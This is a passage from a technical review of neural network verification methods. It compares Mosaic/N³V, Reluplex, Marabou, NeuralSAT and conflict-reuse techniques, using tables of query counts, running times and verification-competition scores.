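| cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 | 4.3 |
| cruise control with fallback | 5,100 | 72 | 15 | 4.8 |
| do not climb | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 | 5.8 |
| do not descend | 88.9 million | 10,400 | 1,800 | 5.8 |
| descend at 1,500 | 451.3 billion | 58,800 | 12,500 | 4.7 |
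| climb at 1,500 | 374.4 billion | 62,500 | 13,100 | 4.8 |
| strengthen descent to 1,500 | 9.1 trillion | 64,100 | 18,600 | 3.4 |
| strengthen climb to 1,500 | 18.2 trillion | 76,000 | 21,800 | 3.5 |
| strengthen descent to 2,500 | 39.0 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 | 3.5 |
| strengthen climb to 2,500 | 19.4 trillion | 67,700 | 18,600 | 3.6 |

The 39 trillion is an estimate of how many conjunctions a tool like DNNV might have to generate. DNNV does not support nonlinear properties, so Teuber and colleagues could not run it on these specifications. They exported Mosaic's Boolean skeleton and applied projected model counting, which calculates how many assignments satisfy a formula. They call the result an upper bound and acknowledge that DNNV's rewriting rules may produce fewer.

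The bound can be loose even for a tiny formula. The five-case specification for the small network has 50 assignments that satisfy its skeleton, but multiplying out its "and"s and "or"s gives only five conjunctions. The first number is higher because each combination of values for the irrelevant atoms counts as a separate assignment. With about 110 atoms, the gap could be enormous.

Grouping also accounts for only a small part of the reduction from 39 trillion assignments to 19,000 queries. Removing arithmetic contradictions reduces the assignments to 66,700 cases, a factor of nearly 600 million, and grouping then reduces those cases to 19,000 queries, a factor of 3.5. DNNV also has to remove contradictory conjunctions before it calls a verifier, so it would never make 39 trillion reachability calls, but it might have to generate and check a very long list of conjunctions. Mosaic avoids this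 by checking the arithmetic while it searches, and it made only 78,500 such checks for this specification. Ordinary DPLL(T) has the same advantage because it learns from each contradiction.

The fairest comparison with DPLL(T) is therefore between the separate cases and the grouped queries. It is still approximate, because DPLL(T) might use clauses learned from earlier reachability calls to rule out some cases.

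### From fewer calls to less time

The published running times give a rough estimate of how much time the smaller number of calls saves. For the network with 39 trillion assignments, N³V took 3.66 hours to process about 19,000 queries, or 0.7 seconds per query. If each of the 66,700 separate cases had taken as long, the run would have lasted almost 13 hours. By the same calculation, all eight networks together would have taken about 114 hours instead of 28.

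This estimate assumes that the timed runs used the same approximation setting as the counts and that every call takes about the same time. It probably overstates the saving, because a query with a single unsafe case is often easier than one with several. Some of the running time also goes into generating queries and testing regions with the SMT solver, and this part depends less on the number of reachability calls. But the saving would be larger than estimated if the slowest tiles had the most unsafe cases.

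Even the higher total amounts to less than five days on a laptop. The counts that Teuber and colleagues report don't support their claim that classical DPLL(T) would become "prohibitively inefficient" for these problems. Saving a factor of about four is valuable when an engineer has to verify a network again after each round of training, but the calculation is feasible without it.

Running N³V with each unsafe case sent as its own query, and everything else unchanged, would measure the saving directly. The code is public, so any researcher could do this. The saving would probably vary between applications. In the airship study, for example, the slowest steps were constructing the linear approximations and searching for counterexamples with the SMT solver, which leaves less time for grouping to save.

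### Adaptive cruise control

The cruise-control experiments are smaller, but they isolate one of Mosaic's components. Teuber and colleagues trained two networks with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a controller for good outcomes in simulation. One has two layers of 64 ReLUs and the other has four. The analysis covers distances from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from -200 to 200, and the controller makes a decision at least every 0.1 seconds.

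Since no query at the coarsest setting has more than 10 unsafe cases, grouping saves at most nine calls per tile.

The next table gives the running times without approximation and with three increasingly fine approximations. The third network is a retrained version of the large one. The last column gives the number of spurious regions that the SMT test filtered out for the original large network.

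| Approximation | Small network | Large network | Large network, retrained | Spurious regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s | 5,658 |
| coarse | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s | 1,889 |
| medium | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s | 5,604 |
| fine | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s | 1,306 |

The coarse approximation was faster than no approximation for all three networks, and it more than halved the time for the two large ones. Finer approximations had mixed effects. The medium setting was the slowest for the original large network and the fastest for the retrained one, so an engineer could not easily choose the best setting in advance. Teuber and colleagues suspect that this is because a finer approximation produces more queries, and because replacing OVERT's maxima and minima with linear constraints sometimes makes a nominally finer approximation less precise. The second explanation fits the 5,604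 spurious regions at the medium setting, which is almost as many as with no approximation.

N³V found the large network unsafe, with wrong actions for about 3% of its inputs. Teuber and colleagues then retrained it twice, with up to about 13% of the training runs starting inside the counterexample regions. The retrained network was safe except at distances below 0.08 combined with relative speeds between -2 and 0.1. These cases cover less than 0.001% of the analysed range, and a backup controller that brakes fully could handle them. Outside them, the proof holds for trips of any length. The retraining depended on N³V's complete list of counterexample regions, which a tool that stops at the first violation would not provide.

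### Comparisons with other tools

Teuber and colleagues also gave the two large cruise-control networks to general SMT solvers, with the network and the specification written as one formula. They actually ran these comparisons, with a limit of 12 hours per run:

| Tool | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |
| dReal | no answer in 12 h | no answer in 12 h |
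| Z3 | "unknown" after 510 s | "unknown" after 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | "unknown" after 2,550 s | "unknown" after 2,269 s |
| cvc5 | no answer in 12 h | no answer in 12 h |
| MathSAT | no answer in 12 h | no answer in 12 h |
| N³V | unsafe, 87 s | safe, 124 s |

A method from Genin and colleagues, which replaces curved conditions with boxes and passes the problem to Z3, did not finish on the original network within 50 hours. These differences are so large that repeated runs probably wouldn't change the conclusion that a reachability tool is far better suited to 256 ReLUs than a general solver, which Teuber and colleagues call unsurprising. However, the comparisons don't isolate the effect of grouping, because the competing solvers lack both the grouping and the reachability tool. A comparison with a DPLL(T) loop that uses nnenum as its theory solver would be much more informative.

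N³V was also compared with closed-loop tools, which follow a network and the physical system together for a limited time. These tools started from a region containing 0.009% of the states that N³V covered. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR gave no answer in any of the 4, 10 and 12 configurations tried, respectively. N³V proved safety for unlimited time in 124 seconds, its time for the retrained network.

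The times of 711 and 124 seconds are for different tasks. N³V starts with an invariant and a finished proof about the cars' motion, and its 124 seconds exclude the work of producing them. A closed-loop tool computes the motion itself and needs no such proof. Its result here is still very weak, because the longest interval between two decisions in this model is 0.1 seconds.

Teuber and colleagues also tried to obtain an unlimited guarantee from NNV by checking that the car never leaves the invariant. NNV can't represent the invariant's curved boundary, so they had to leave out the states closest to it, where a wrong action is most likely. With one choice of settings, the check accepted the retrained network for distances between 2 and 3, but it also accepted the original network, which has known counterexamples. This failure is stronger evidence against using NNV for this purpose than against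 NNV at the task it was designed for.

The closed-loop tools in this comparison came from a 2022 competition, and newer ones now exist. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of NNV that handles more kinds of networks and has a probabilistic mode for problems that would take too long to analyze exactly. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explores whether one framework can combine closed-loop analysis with the fast bounding methods of the best tools for verifying networks in isolation. The gap that Teuber and colleagues measured may therefore have changed.

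### More inputs, smaller networks

The largest networks in these experiments have 270 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues compare this with 100 ReLUs in contemporary work on properties that cover a network's whole input space, and with 30 neurons in related work on unlimited-time safety. Other verifiers can handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check a tiny neighbourhood of one input, where most neurons never switch. N³V's results are impressive for the problem it solves, but the networks all have very few varying inputs, with two for cruise control and three for collision avoidance.

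Prebet and colleagues tested the tool, now called NCubeV, on a problem with more inputs. Their networks control a simulated car in a single highway lane by braking, idling or accelerating. Their inputs are the states of up to five cars, including the one they control.

They checked the first network with only one other car. The tool took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 counterexample regions. They trained the second network with other cars braking hard more often, and reduced it to two layers of 16 neurons because the time to verify a network and list the regions grows exponentially with network size. This network was also unsafe. Checking it for two to five cars took 1.9 hours and produced 11,059 regions.

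The second highway network has only 32 hidden neurons, but its analysis took far longer than the 87 seconds for the large cruise-control network, which has 256. The extra inputs may not be the only reason, since the specification is also different and the list of regions is long. Still, the comparison shows that the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to how long N³V will take. It also suggests that engineers may have to choose a smaller network to be able to verify it at all, even though it might drive less well.

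The second highway network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated test runs with a hard-braking car ahead. When Prebet and colleagues started simulations from the counterexample regions instead, they found 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with the car ahead braking hard. From 181 and 40 starting points, respectively, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps had caused these crashes. With finer steps they disappeared, but almost all the crashes under the network's own control remained.

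The highway study confirms that a complete list of violations can reveal faults that ordinary testing misses. It provides little evidence about the effect of grouping, because Prebet and colleagues report neither the number of queries nor a run without grouping. It also adds no safe network to the short list from the original experiments. Teuber and colleagues had already said that the main obstacle to further case studies was the shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time.

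nnenum has changed as well. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), its developers added a further way to compute approximate bounds and an option to solve linear programs with Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. Faster reachability calls would shorten N³V's running times, but they would also make repeated calls less costly, so grouping might save fewer hours than it did with the older version.

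## What changes when the network analysis runs inside the solver?

Mosaic's SAT solver works only with the atoms of the specification. The reachability tool splits neurons itself, and the solver receives no information about which ones it split or why. In another family of verifiers, the SAT solver chooses whether each ReLU is on or off, and a theory solver built for neural networks checks each partial assignment. The specifications for these verifiers are usually simple, often a region of inputs and one condition on the outputs, so nearly all of the search concerns the network.

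### Reluplex, Planet and Marabou

If a formula describes each ReLU with an "or", the SAT solver may have to try every combination of neuron states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by moving the ReLUs into the theory solver, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts with values that may violate some constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, its input and its output, which may not satisfy the ReLU equation until a later step repairs them.

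The Reluplex paper gives an example network with two hidden neurons that returns the absolute value of its single input. The query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5, which requires one hidden neuron to return 0.5. The number entering that neuron is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well. It then sets the network's input to 0.5 and the number entering the other neuron to -0.5. All constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting on any neuron.

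Repairs don't always succeed, so Reluplex splits on a neuron after repairing it five times. This is called splitting on demand, because the theory solver requests a case split from the SAT solver only when necessary. Reluplex also derives tighter bounds as it runs, and these often determine a neuron's state without a split. Katz and colleagues observed that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, Reluplex often didn't have to split on the rest.

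Reluplex solved all eight simple, satisfiable properties in a test on the ACAS Xu networks, taking at most 93 seconds for each. Among the general solvers, which had a limit of four hours per run, the optimizer Gurobi solved three, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Proving safety was much harder. For one property, Reluplex needed about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits to verify 41 of the 45 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four.

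Planet appeared in the same year and, according to Duong and colleagues, also moved the two cases of each ReLU from the Boolean formula into the theory solver. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, added over-approximation and more ways to derive bounds. It can also divide the input region to create smaller problems, which works well for ACAS Xu's five inputs. But the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this technique takes too much computation for networks with image inputs.

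### What splitting on demand gives up

Duong and colleagues argue that Planet and Reluplex relied so heavily on splitting on demand that they lost the benefits of clause learning, theory propagation and restarts found in modern SMT solvers. In a restart, the solver abandons its current decisions and begins again in a different order, but keeps the clauses it has learned.

This criticism only partly applies to Reluplex. Katz and colleagues describe a case where the solver has made eight nested splits and then finds a contradiction caused by the fifth. Reluplex can immediately undo splits eight, seven and six, which is a form of conflict analysis. It also derives a neuron's state from its bounds, which is a form of propagation. But Katz and colleagues don't mention restarts or keeping clauses for use in distant parts of the search, and both are central to NeuralSAT, Duong and colleagues' verifier.

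### How NeuralSAT searches

NeuralSAT creates one true/false variable for each hidden neuron. For the small network with two hidden neurons, v3 is true if x3 is on and v4 is true if x4 is on. The initial clauses, v3 ∨ ¬v3 and v4 ∨ ¬v4, are always true, so the SAT solver starts with no information about the network and gets all of it later from the theory solver.

For each partial choice of neuron states, the theory solver works as follows:

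1. It builds a linear program from the input limits, the unsafe output condition and the states chosen so far. A decided ReLU is just a linear constraint, and the program leaves out the undecided ones. If the program has no solution, the theory solver reports a conflict.
2. If the program has a solution and every neuron has a state, the solution is a real counterexample and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, it uses linear programming to narrow the input ranges and then computes bounds for every neuron and output. If these bounds exclude the unsafe outputs, it reports a conflict.
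4. It looks for undecided neurons whose bounds allow only one state and assigns that state. This adds only about 4% to the running time on average, because the bounds are already available.

If no conflict occurs, the SAT solver chooses another neuron to split. It estimates how much splitting each undecided neuron would improve the output bounds and picks one of the most promising.

### A proof in four iterations

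Duong and colleagues use the small network to show how this search proves that x5 ≤ 0. The unsafe condition is x5 > 0.

| Iteration | States so far | What the theory solver finds | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x5 ≤ 1 | the SAT solver tries x4 off |
| 2 | x4 off | x5 ≤ -1, a conflict | it learns the clause v4 |
| 3 | x4 on | x3 ≥ 0.5 and x5 ≤ 0.5 | the theory solver infers that x3 is on |
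| 4 | x4 on, x3 on | no solution to the linear program | it learns ¬v4 and returns "unsatisfiable" |

In iteration 1, x3 is at least 0 and x4 is at most 2. Since x5 = -x3 + x4 - 1, the output x5 is at most 1. This bound doesn't exclude x5 > 0, so the solver has to split.

Turning x4 off sets it to zero, which leaves x5 = -x3 - 1. This can't exceed -1, so no unsafe output is possible. The only decision so far was to turn x4 off, so the learned clause is v4, meaning that x4 must be on. The solver undoes its decision, and propagation then makes v4 true.

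In iteration 3, x4 is on, so x1 + x2 > 1. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must be positive. The input to the first neuron, 1 - 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, is therefore at least 1 - 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, so that neuron must be on. The output is now at most -0.5 + 2 - 1 = 0.5. This still allows x5 > 0, but the solver has determined the state of x3 without a split.

With both neurons on, the network is affine and x5 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 - 3. An unsafe output would require 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 > 3, but the left side is at most 2.5 on the permitted inputs, so the linear program has no solution. The state of x3 followed from the state of x4, so the conflict depends only on v4 and the solver learns ¬v4. This contradicts the earlier clause and no decision remains to undo, so the property holds.

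The example uses loose bounds to keep the arithmetic simple. NeuralSAT takes its bounds from LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN also uses, which replaces each ReLU with a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound. For the small network, these can be

```
x4 <= (x1 + x2 + 3)/3
x3 >= s*(1 - 0.5*x1 + 0.5*x2)     for any slope s from 0 to 1
```

Substituting them into the formula for x5 gives

```
x5 <= (1/3 + s/2)*x1 + (1/3 - s/2)*x2 - s
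```

With s = 0, the largest value of the right side on the input box is 1, the same as in iteration 1. With s = 1 it is about 0.17, and with s = 2/3 it is exactly 0. A good choice of slope would therefore prove the property in the first iteration, without search. α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to optimize its bounds in this way. Better bounds and better search are partly interchangeable, so it is hard to tell which accounts for a tool's success.

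### How one conflict rules out other branches

In a larger network, a conflict can depend on several earlier clauses. Duong and colleagues give an example with four of them:

```
c1:  ¬v1 ∨ v2
c2:  ¬v1 ∨ v3 ∨ v5
c3:  ¬v2 ∨ v4
c4:  ¬v3 ∨ ¬v4
```

Suppose the solver turned neuron 5 off at its third decision and neuron 1 on at its sixth. Clause c1 then forces neuron 2 on, c3 forces neuron 4 on, and c2 forces neuron 3 on. But under c4, neurons 3 and 4 can't both be on.

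To find the cause, the solver works backwards from c4. It replaces v3 with the reasons for it in c2, v4 with the reason in c3, and v2 with the reason in c1. This produces a new clause, ¬v1 ∨ v5, which shows that the conflict came from the third and sixth decisions alone. The solver can therefore return to the third decision, skipping the fourth and fifth. Since neuron 5 is still off, the new clause immediately forces neuron 1 off.

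In the largest network that Duong and colleagues tested, which has 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses contained 16 neuron states on average. A clause of that length can rule out 2^62,448 combinations, or one in every 65,536. Any method that abandons a failed branch after 16 decisions rules out just as many, so a learned clause saves additional work only if it leaves out some of the decisions that led to the conflict, or if the solver later makes its decisions in a different order.

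### What the restart experiment measured

Restarts create that different order. NeuralSAT restarts after 300 nodes of the search tree or 50 seconds, and Duong and colleagues allowed at most three restarts per problem in their experiment.

They ran NeuralSAT with and without restarts on 60 robustness problems for image classifiers with 9,000 to 49,000 neurons. To make the set difficult, they had removed every problem that α,β-CROWN or a similar tool, MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds. Each problem had a limit of 30 minutes, and they used the median of three runs. With restarts, NeuralSAT solved 58 problems instead of 38.

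Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of clause learning. It also doesn't show whether restarts helped because of the learned clauses or because they gave the solver another chance to choose good neurons. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without learned clauses would bring little benefit, because it would be like rerunning the program with a different random seed, but they didn't test this. Restarts reduced the median number of iterations by only 11% and the median number of decisions by 9%, which would be consistent with restarts mainly helping a few searches that began badly.

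α,β-CROWN solved all 60 problems without this kind of clause learning. NeuralSAT outperformed Marabou on larger networks, where Marabou stopped with errors, but each solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems. The difference on larger networks could come from clause learning, better bounds or simply broader support for network types.

### Stable neurons

A neuron is stable if it has the same state for every input under consideration. Some earlier methods modified the network to create more stable neurons, so they no longer verified the original network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriStable, an extension of NeuralSAT that looks for neurons that become stable because of decisions the solver has already made.

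The example network has two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs, and the property to verify is that output y0 is always larger than output y1. Fast approximate bounds put one neuron's input between -0.16 and 0.9, so the neuron could be on or off. Linear programming raises the lower bound to 0, so the solver can treat the neuron as on and never has to consider both cases. This reduces the possible combinations of neuron states from 16 to 8.

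The tighter bounds also raise the lower bound on the difference between y0 and y1 from -0.1663 to -0.0942. The property is proved only when this bound is positive, so VeriStable still has to split. It chooses another neuron and analyses both of its states in parallel. With the neuron off, the difference is at least 0.0001, so this branch is safe and VeriStable records that any counterexample must have the neuron on. With the neuron on, the lower bound is only -0.0941, so the search continues in that branch.

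Duong and colleagues report that VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT. This ratio depends heavily on the difficulty of the problems, because a moderate improvement can produce a very large ratio if a benchmark is slightly too hard for the older tool. Duong and colleagues also list restarts among VeriStable's additions, but the NeuralSAT paper describes restarts too, so the 12-fold gain and the earlier 53% can't be multiplied together. NeuralSAT has since adopted VeriStable's parallel search and stable-neuron analysis, according to *NeuralSAT*, a later description of the tool by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer.

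### Where the repeated work arises

NeuralSAT's published algorithm computes bounds for the whole network at every node of the search tree. If the tree has D nodes, the total cost is roughly

```
D * (B + L)
```

where B is the cost of computing bounds for every layer and L is the cost of the linear programs. Choosing the next neuron takes further computation, because the solver estimates the effect of many possible splits.

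Some of this work repeats earlier results. In iteration 2 of the small proof, turning x4 off adds the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 1, but each input can still take every value in its original range, so the bounds on x3 are the same as in iteration 1. An exact star-set tool avoids this repetition because both parts of a split star continue from the layer where the split occurred.

But recomputing bounds can also be useful. In iteration 3, turning x4 on narrows the range of x2 enough to determine the state of x3. In a deeper network, a decision about a late neuron can narrow the input ranges enough to determine the state of neurons in earlier layers. A tool that only moves forward through the layers would miss this. Mosaic removes a different kind of repetition, in which the tool recomputes exactly the same stars and gains nothing.

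Learned clauses reduce D because the solver never visits a node that a clause rules out. Stable neurons also reduce D by removing splits. Restarts can increase D at first, because the solver may repeat some of its analysis before the learned clauses save enough work to compensate.

Incremental bounds reduce the work at each node. A new decision can only shrink the set of possible inputs, so every bound from the previous node remains valid and the solver only has to improve it. Reluplex applies this throughout its search, updating one set of equations and bounds instead of rebuilding them. α,β-CROWN includes the neuron states chosen so far in its bound calculations. Its 2025 version also discards parts of a subproblem that it has already shown to be safe and tightens the bounds of intermediate layers. Its developers report a reduction of more than 50% in running time for one type of control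 problem, in a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues.

Analysing many nodes in parallel can shorten the total time considerably, though it doesn't reduce the number of analyses. The disadvantage is that the solver starts on some nodes before it has learned from others. In the VeriStable example, the safe branch yields a clause requiring a neuron to be on, but the solver is already analysing that case. A sequential solver would have used the clause to choose its next step, whereas in a parallel search it can help only elsewhere in the tree or after a restart.

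### Results in the verification competition

VNN-COMP compares these designs after their developers have had time to optimize them. α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound, which repeatedly splits a problem and discards every part that its bounds prove safe. NeuralSAT and Marabou use the SMT approach, and nnenum uses star sets. A tool can earn at most 100 points per benchmark.

| Year | Regular benchmarks | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou | nnenum |
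|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | 1,200.0 (1st) | 1,113.1 (2nd) | 751.0 (4th) | 572.5 (5th) |
| 2025 | 16 | 1,566.9 (1st) | 1,430.2 (2nd) | not ranked | 740.3 (6th) |
| 2026 | 24 | 2,344.0 (1st) | 1,725.5 (4th) | not ranked | 489.3 (11th) |

The 2024 row uses the updated results that Duong and colleagues reprint. In 2025 the organizers calculated a second set of scores, accepting counterexamples that violated the property only within a small numerical tolerance. In this second set, α,β-CROWN received the full 1,600 points, NeuralSAT received 1,360.1, and nnenum moved up to fifth place.

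Part of the difference between the tools comes from the range of networks they support. In 2025, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT entered all 16 benchmarks and nnenum entered 11. In 2026, α,β-CROWN entered 24, NeuralSAT 22 and nnenum 13.

NeuralSAT's average score fell from 89 points per benchmark in 2025 to 72 in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list 94 NeuralSAT answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Before scaling the scores, the organizers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a correct one, so these errors probably lowered its total. The two competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. If that is accurate, the tool hadn't changed, and the drop came from new benchmarks, stronger competitors and a different way of checking counterexamples. NeuralSAT still proved 1,639 properties safe in 2026, slightly more than third-placed PyRAT.

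α,β-CROWN's lead also depends on careful configuration. Its developers adjust about ten settings for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT uses the same settings throughout. When Duong and colleagues ran both on the 2024 benchmarks, a newer version of NeuralSAT proved 1,296 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,298. With its default settings, α,β-CROWN solved only 113 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, which both tools had otherwise solved completely. These tests come from NeuralSAT's own developers and used their hardware. Still, they suggest that an engineer with an unfamiliar network may not get the performance that the competition scores imply.

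These results show that conflict-driven search can compete with the best verifiers, but they don't show that it is necessary. The winning tool combines fast bounds with branch and bound, and NeuralSAT uses the same bounds library. To measure the SAT solver's contribution, a researcher would have to change the search while keeping the bounds, hardware and settings fixed.

### Can the two integrations work together?

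Mosaic and NeuralSAT use a SAT solver for different parts of the problem:

| | Mosaic | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|
| The SAT solver decides | which atoms of the specification are true | which neurons are on |
| Complicated specifications | divides them into queries that a reachability tool accepts | expects an input condition and an output condition |
| Nonlinear constraints | approximates them and checks possible violations exactly | its linear programs can't represent them |
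| Repetition it reduces | analysing the same inputs for several output conditions | exploring combinations of neuron states that fail for a known reason |

Because of this division, neither approach replaces the other. For example, the 2026 competition's extended track included 50 nonlinear cruise-control problems, but NeuralSAT entered only the regular track. Mosaic could still use NeuralSAT in place of nnenum. Mosaic would create one query for each input region, and NeuralSAT would search the neuron states within that region.

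The main obstacle is that Mosaic needs every counterexample region, while NeuralSAT stops at the first counterexample. A modified NeuralSAT could continue by adding a clause that excludes the combination of neuron states it just found. A complete set of neuron states describes one activation region, so the clause would remove only that region. NeuralSAT could keep the clauses it has already learned, and its linear programs would remain convex. This would be simpler than excluding the region from the input constraints, as the general enumeration procedure does.

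The benefit might be small for the networks Mosaic has verified so far. Duong and colleagues explain that NeuralSAT splits the input ranges instead of the neurons when a network has few inputs. The cruise-control and aircraft queries have only two or three varying inputs, so NeuralSAT would probably make little use of its clauses about neurons. A controller with more inputs, such as the one in the highway study, would be a better test.

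A closer integration would put the specification's atoms and the neuron states into the same SAT problem. The theory solver could then check one set of bounds against every output condition and report at once which conditions are impossible, which an off-the-shelf reachability tool can't do. This would avoid repeating the analysis without needing a separate grouping step.

The learned clauses would have to include the output condition they depend on. NeuralSAT learned that x4 must be on because it was searching for outputs above 0. That clause would be wrong in a search for outputs below -3, since the input (-1, 2) turns x4 off and produces -3.5. The clause "x4 is on, or x5 is not above 0" is correct in both searches. NeuralSAT can omit the condition because it checks one fixed property per run, but a combined solver would need it to give correct answers.

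## What other designs reduce the number of network analyses?

A verifier can keep learned clauses about neuron states after a query ends. If it has shown that a combination of states can't produce an unsafe output, it can often skip that combination in a later query about the same network. Other designs postpone the network analysis until the rest of the problem has a consistent solution, or start with a rough analysis and refine it only where it fails. All of these reduce the work of repeated analysis differently from Mosaic, and some could be combined with it.

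### Carrying conflicts from one query to the next

Engineers rarely ask a verifier only one question about a network. To find out how far an input can change before the network's answer changes, for example, they run the verifier on a series of regions of different sizes. Existing verifiers usually start each run from scratch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, add a memory that works with any verifier that splits on neuron states:

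1. When the verifier finds that a set of neuron states is impossible under the current query, it stores the set as a conflict, together with the query's identifier.
2. Before the next query, it loads the conflicts that are still valid into a SAT solver.
3. At each node of the new search, it computes bounds as usual. If they don't settle the node, the SAT solver compares the neuron states chosen so far with the stored conflicts. It either rejects the node or derives further neuron states, which the verifier adds as linear constraints.

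A conflict learned from an old query stays valid for a new one if both queries concern the same network and the new query's input region and set of unsafe outputs lie within those of the old query. Any counterexample to the new query with the neuron states in the conflict would also be a counterexample to the old query, because its input would lie in the old region and its output in the old unsafe set. The old run showed that no such counterexample exists.

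To see what this saves, suppose that x5 ≥ -0.75 is unsafe in the small network. On the full input box, the verifier first tries x4 off. The output is then at most -1, so the verifier stores the conflict "x4 off". With x4 on, it finds the counterexample (1, 2), where x5 = -0.5.

An engineer now asks whether the network is safe for x1 ≤ 0.5. Interval bounds allow x5 to reach 0.5, so a verifier starting from scratch would have to split again. With the stored conflict, the SAT solver immediately derives that x4 is on. The bounds then show that x3 is also on, which makes the network affine with x5 at most -1.25. The smaller region is therefore safe, and the verifier did not have to analyze the case where x4 is off.

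A conflict learned on the smaller region cannot be safely reused on the full box. On the smaller region, no unsafe output is possible with x4 on, so a verifier that began there would store the conflict "x4 on". This conflict is wrong on the full box, because x4 is on at the violation at (1, 2). A verifier that reused it would miss the violation and report the network as safe.

### What conflict reuse achieved

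Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on three tasks:

| Task | Result without reuse | Result with reuse |
|---|---|---|
| largest safe change to an image of a digit | 315.6 s on average, 160 of 1,000 solved | 233.5 s on average, 185 of 1,000 solved |
| splitting difficult input regions | 84.1 s on average, 489 of 491 solved | 43.9 s on average, 491 of 491 solved |
| smallest set of inputs that explains a classification | 848.5 inputs on average | 844.2 inputs on average |

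In the first task, the verifier searches for the largest safe radius around an image by trying larger and smaller values in turn. It may load conflicts only from earlier queries with a larger radius. Loading them reduced the average time by a factor of 1.35, but more than 80% of the images remained unsolved with or without them.

The second task had the largest speed-up, a factor of 1.92. Its queries come from training a Lyapunov function, a mathematical certificate that a controller will dock a spacecraft safely. The verifier spends up to five seconds on a query and, if that isn't enough, cuts the input region in half and gives each half 50% more time. Each half lies within the original region, so every conflict from the unfinished run remains valid and can be reused. Elsaleh and colleagues left out 189 queries that needed no cut, but each took less than about five seconds, so including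 them would barely change the speed-up.

In the third task, the verifier searches for a small set of pixels that determines how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced reusable conflicts, and the table covers only those 70. The method was sometimes slower during the first 20 seconds because recording conflicts takes time.

The stored conflicts rarely had a direct effect. In the second task, they ruled out a node or determined a neuron state only 1.7 times per attempt on average. A few such events can still save a lot of work if they occur near the top of the search tree. But Elsaleh and colleagues also changed Marabou to keep its encoding of the network between queries, which may explain part of the speed-up if the baseline lacked this feature. The conflicts may also contain irrelevant neuron states, and removing these could make them more effective.

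Reusing conflicts when one unsafe case lies inside another would not remove most of the repeated calls in DPLL(T), because unsafe cases for the same inputs seldom overlap in this way. Conflicts for x5 ≤ -3 remain valid for x5 ≤ -4, but they may not hold for x5 ≥ 0. Some conflicts don't depend on the output at all. In the small network, no permitted input turns x3 off and x4 on, so this conflict is valid for every output condition. The published method doesn't mark such conflicts. A verifier that did could reuse them for all the unsafe cases of an input region, although it would still have to repeat the rest of the analysis.

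### When the network itself changes

Engineers often compress a network before running it on a small device. Quantization rounds the weights, for example from 1.24 to 1.2, and pruning removes connections or whole neurons. Both change the network, so conflicts from the original may no longer hold. If compression changed the last constant in the small network from -1 to -0.7, x5 could reach -0.7 with x4 off, and the stored conflict for x5 ≥ -0.75 would be wrong.

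Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, therefore test every old conflict on the compressed network before using it. Their program first reduces each conflict to a minimal unsatisfiable core, a contradictory set of neuron states that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. In their example, a path that fixes three neurons shrinks to a core with one. The program skips every combination that contains the core if the core is still contradictory in the compressed network, and searches those combinations otherwise. Outdated cores therefore slow the program but can't cause a wrong verdict.

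Every proof for the ACAS Xu networks kept at least 90% of its cores after quantization (rounding), and 17.4% of the proofs kept all of them. Pruning preserved fewer cores. When Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from small digit classifiers with 20 to 200 hidden neurons, just under half of the proofs kept at least 80% of their cores, and one in six kept no more than about 20%.

MUC-G4's average speed-up was 14.1 for quantization and 9.2 for pruning. These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.92 for conflict reuse in Marabou because the baselines are very different. Li and Li compared their method with a simple solver they built to isolate the effect of the cores, and they acknowledge that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory. They also excluded problems on which both versions timed out. An average of ratios can depend heavily on a few extreme cases, and MUC-G4 was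 much slower than the baseline on three of the pruning problems. The method also requires a finished verification of the original network, which takes time to produce.

### Leaving the network until last

A solver can also leave the network out until it has solved the rest of the problem. *A Lazy Approach to Neural Numerical Planning with Control Parameters* (Heesch, Cimatti and colleagues, ECAI 2024) applies this idea to planning. The program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Some actions have settings, such as how much energy to add when recharging a drone, and a neural network predicts the state that results from a given setting.

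An earlier planner, RAINER, writes every network out as part of the SMT formula. Heesch and colleagues instead treat each network as an uninterpreted function, about which the SMT solver initially knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Their planner works as follows:

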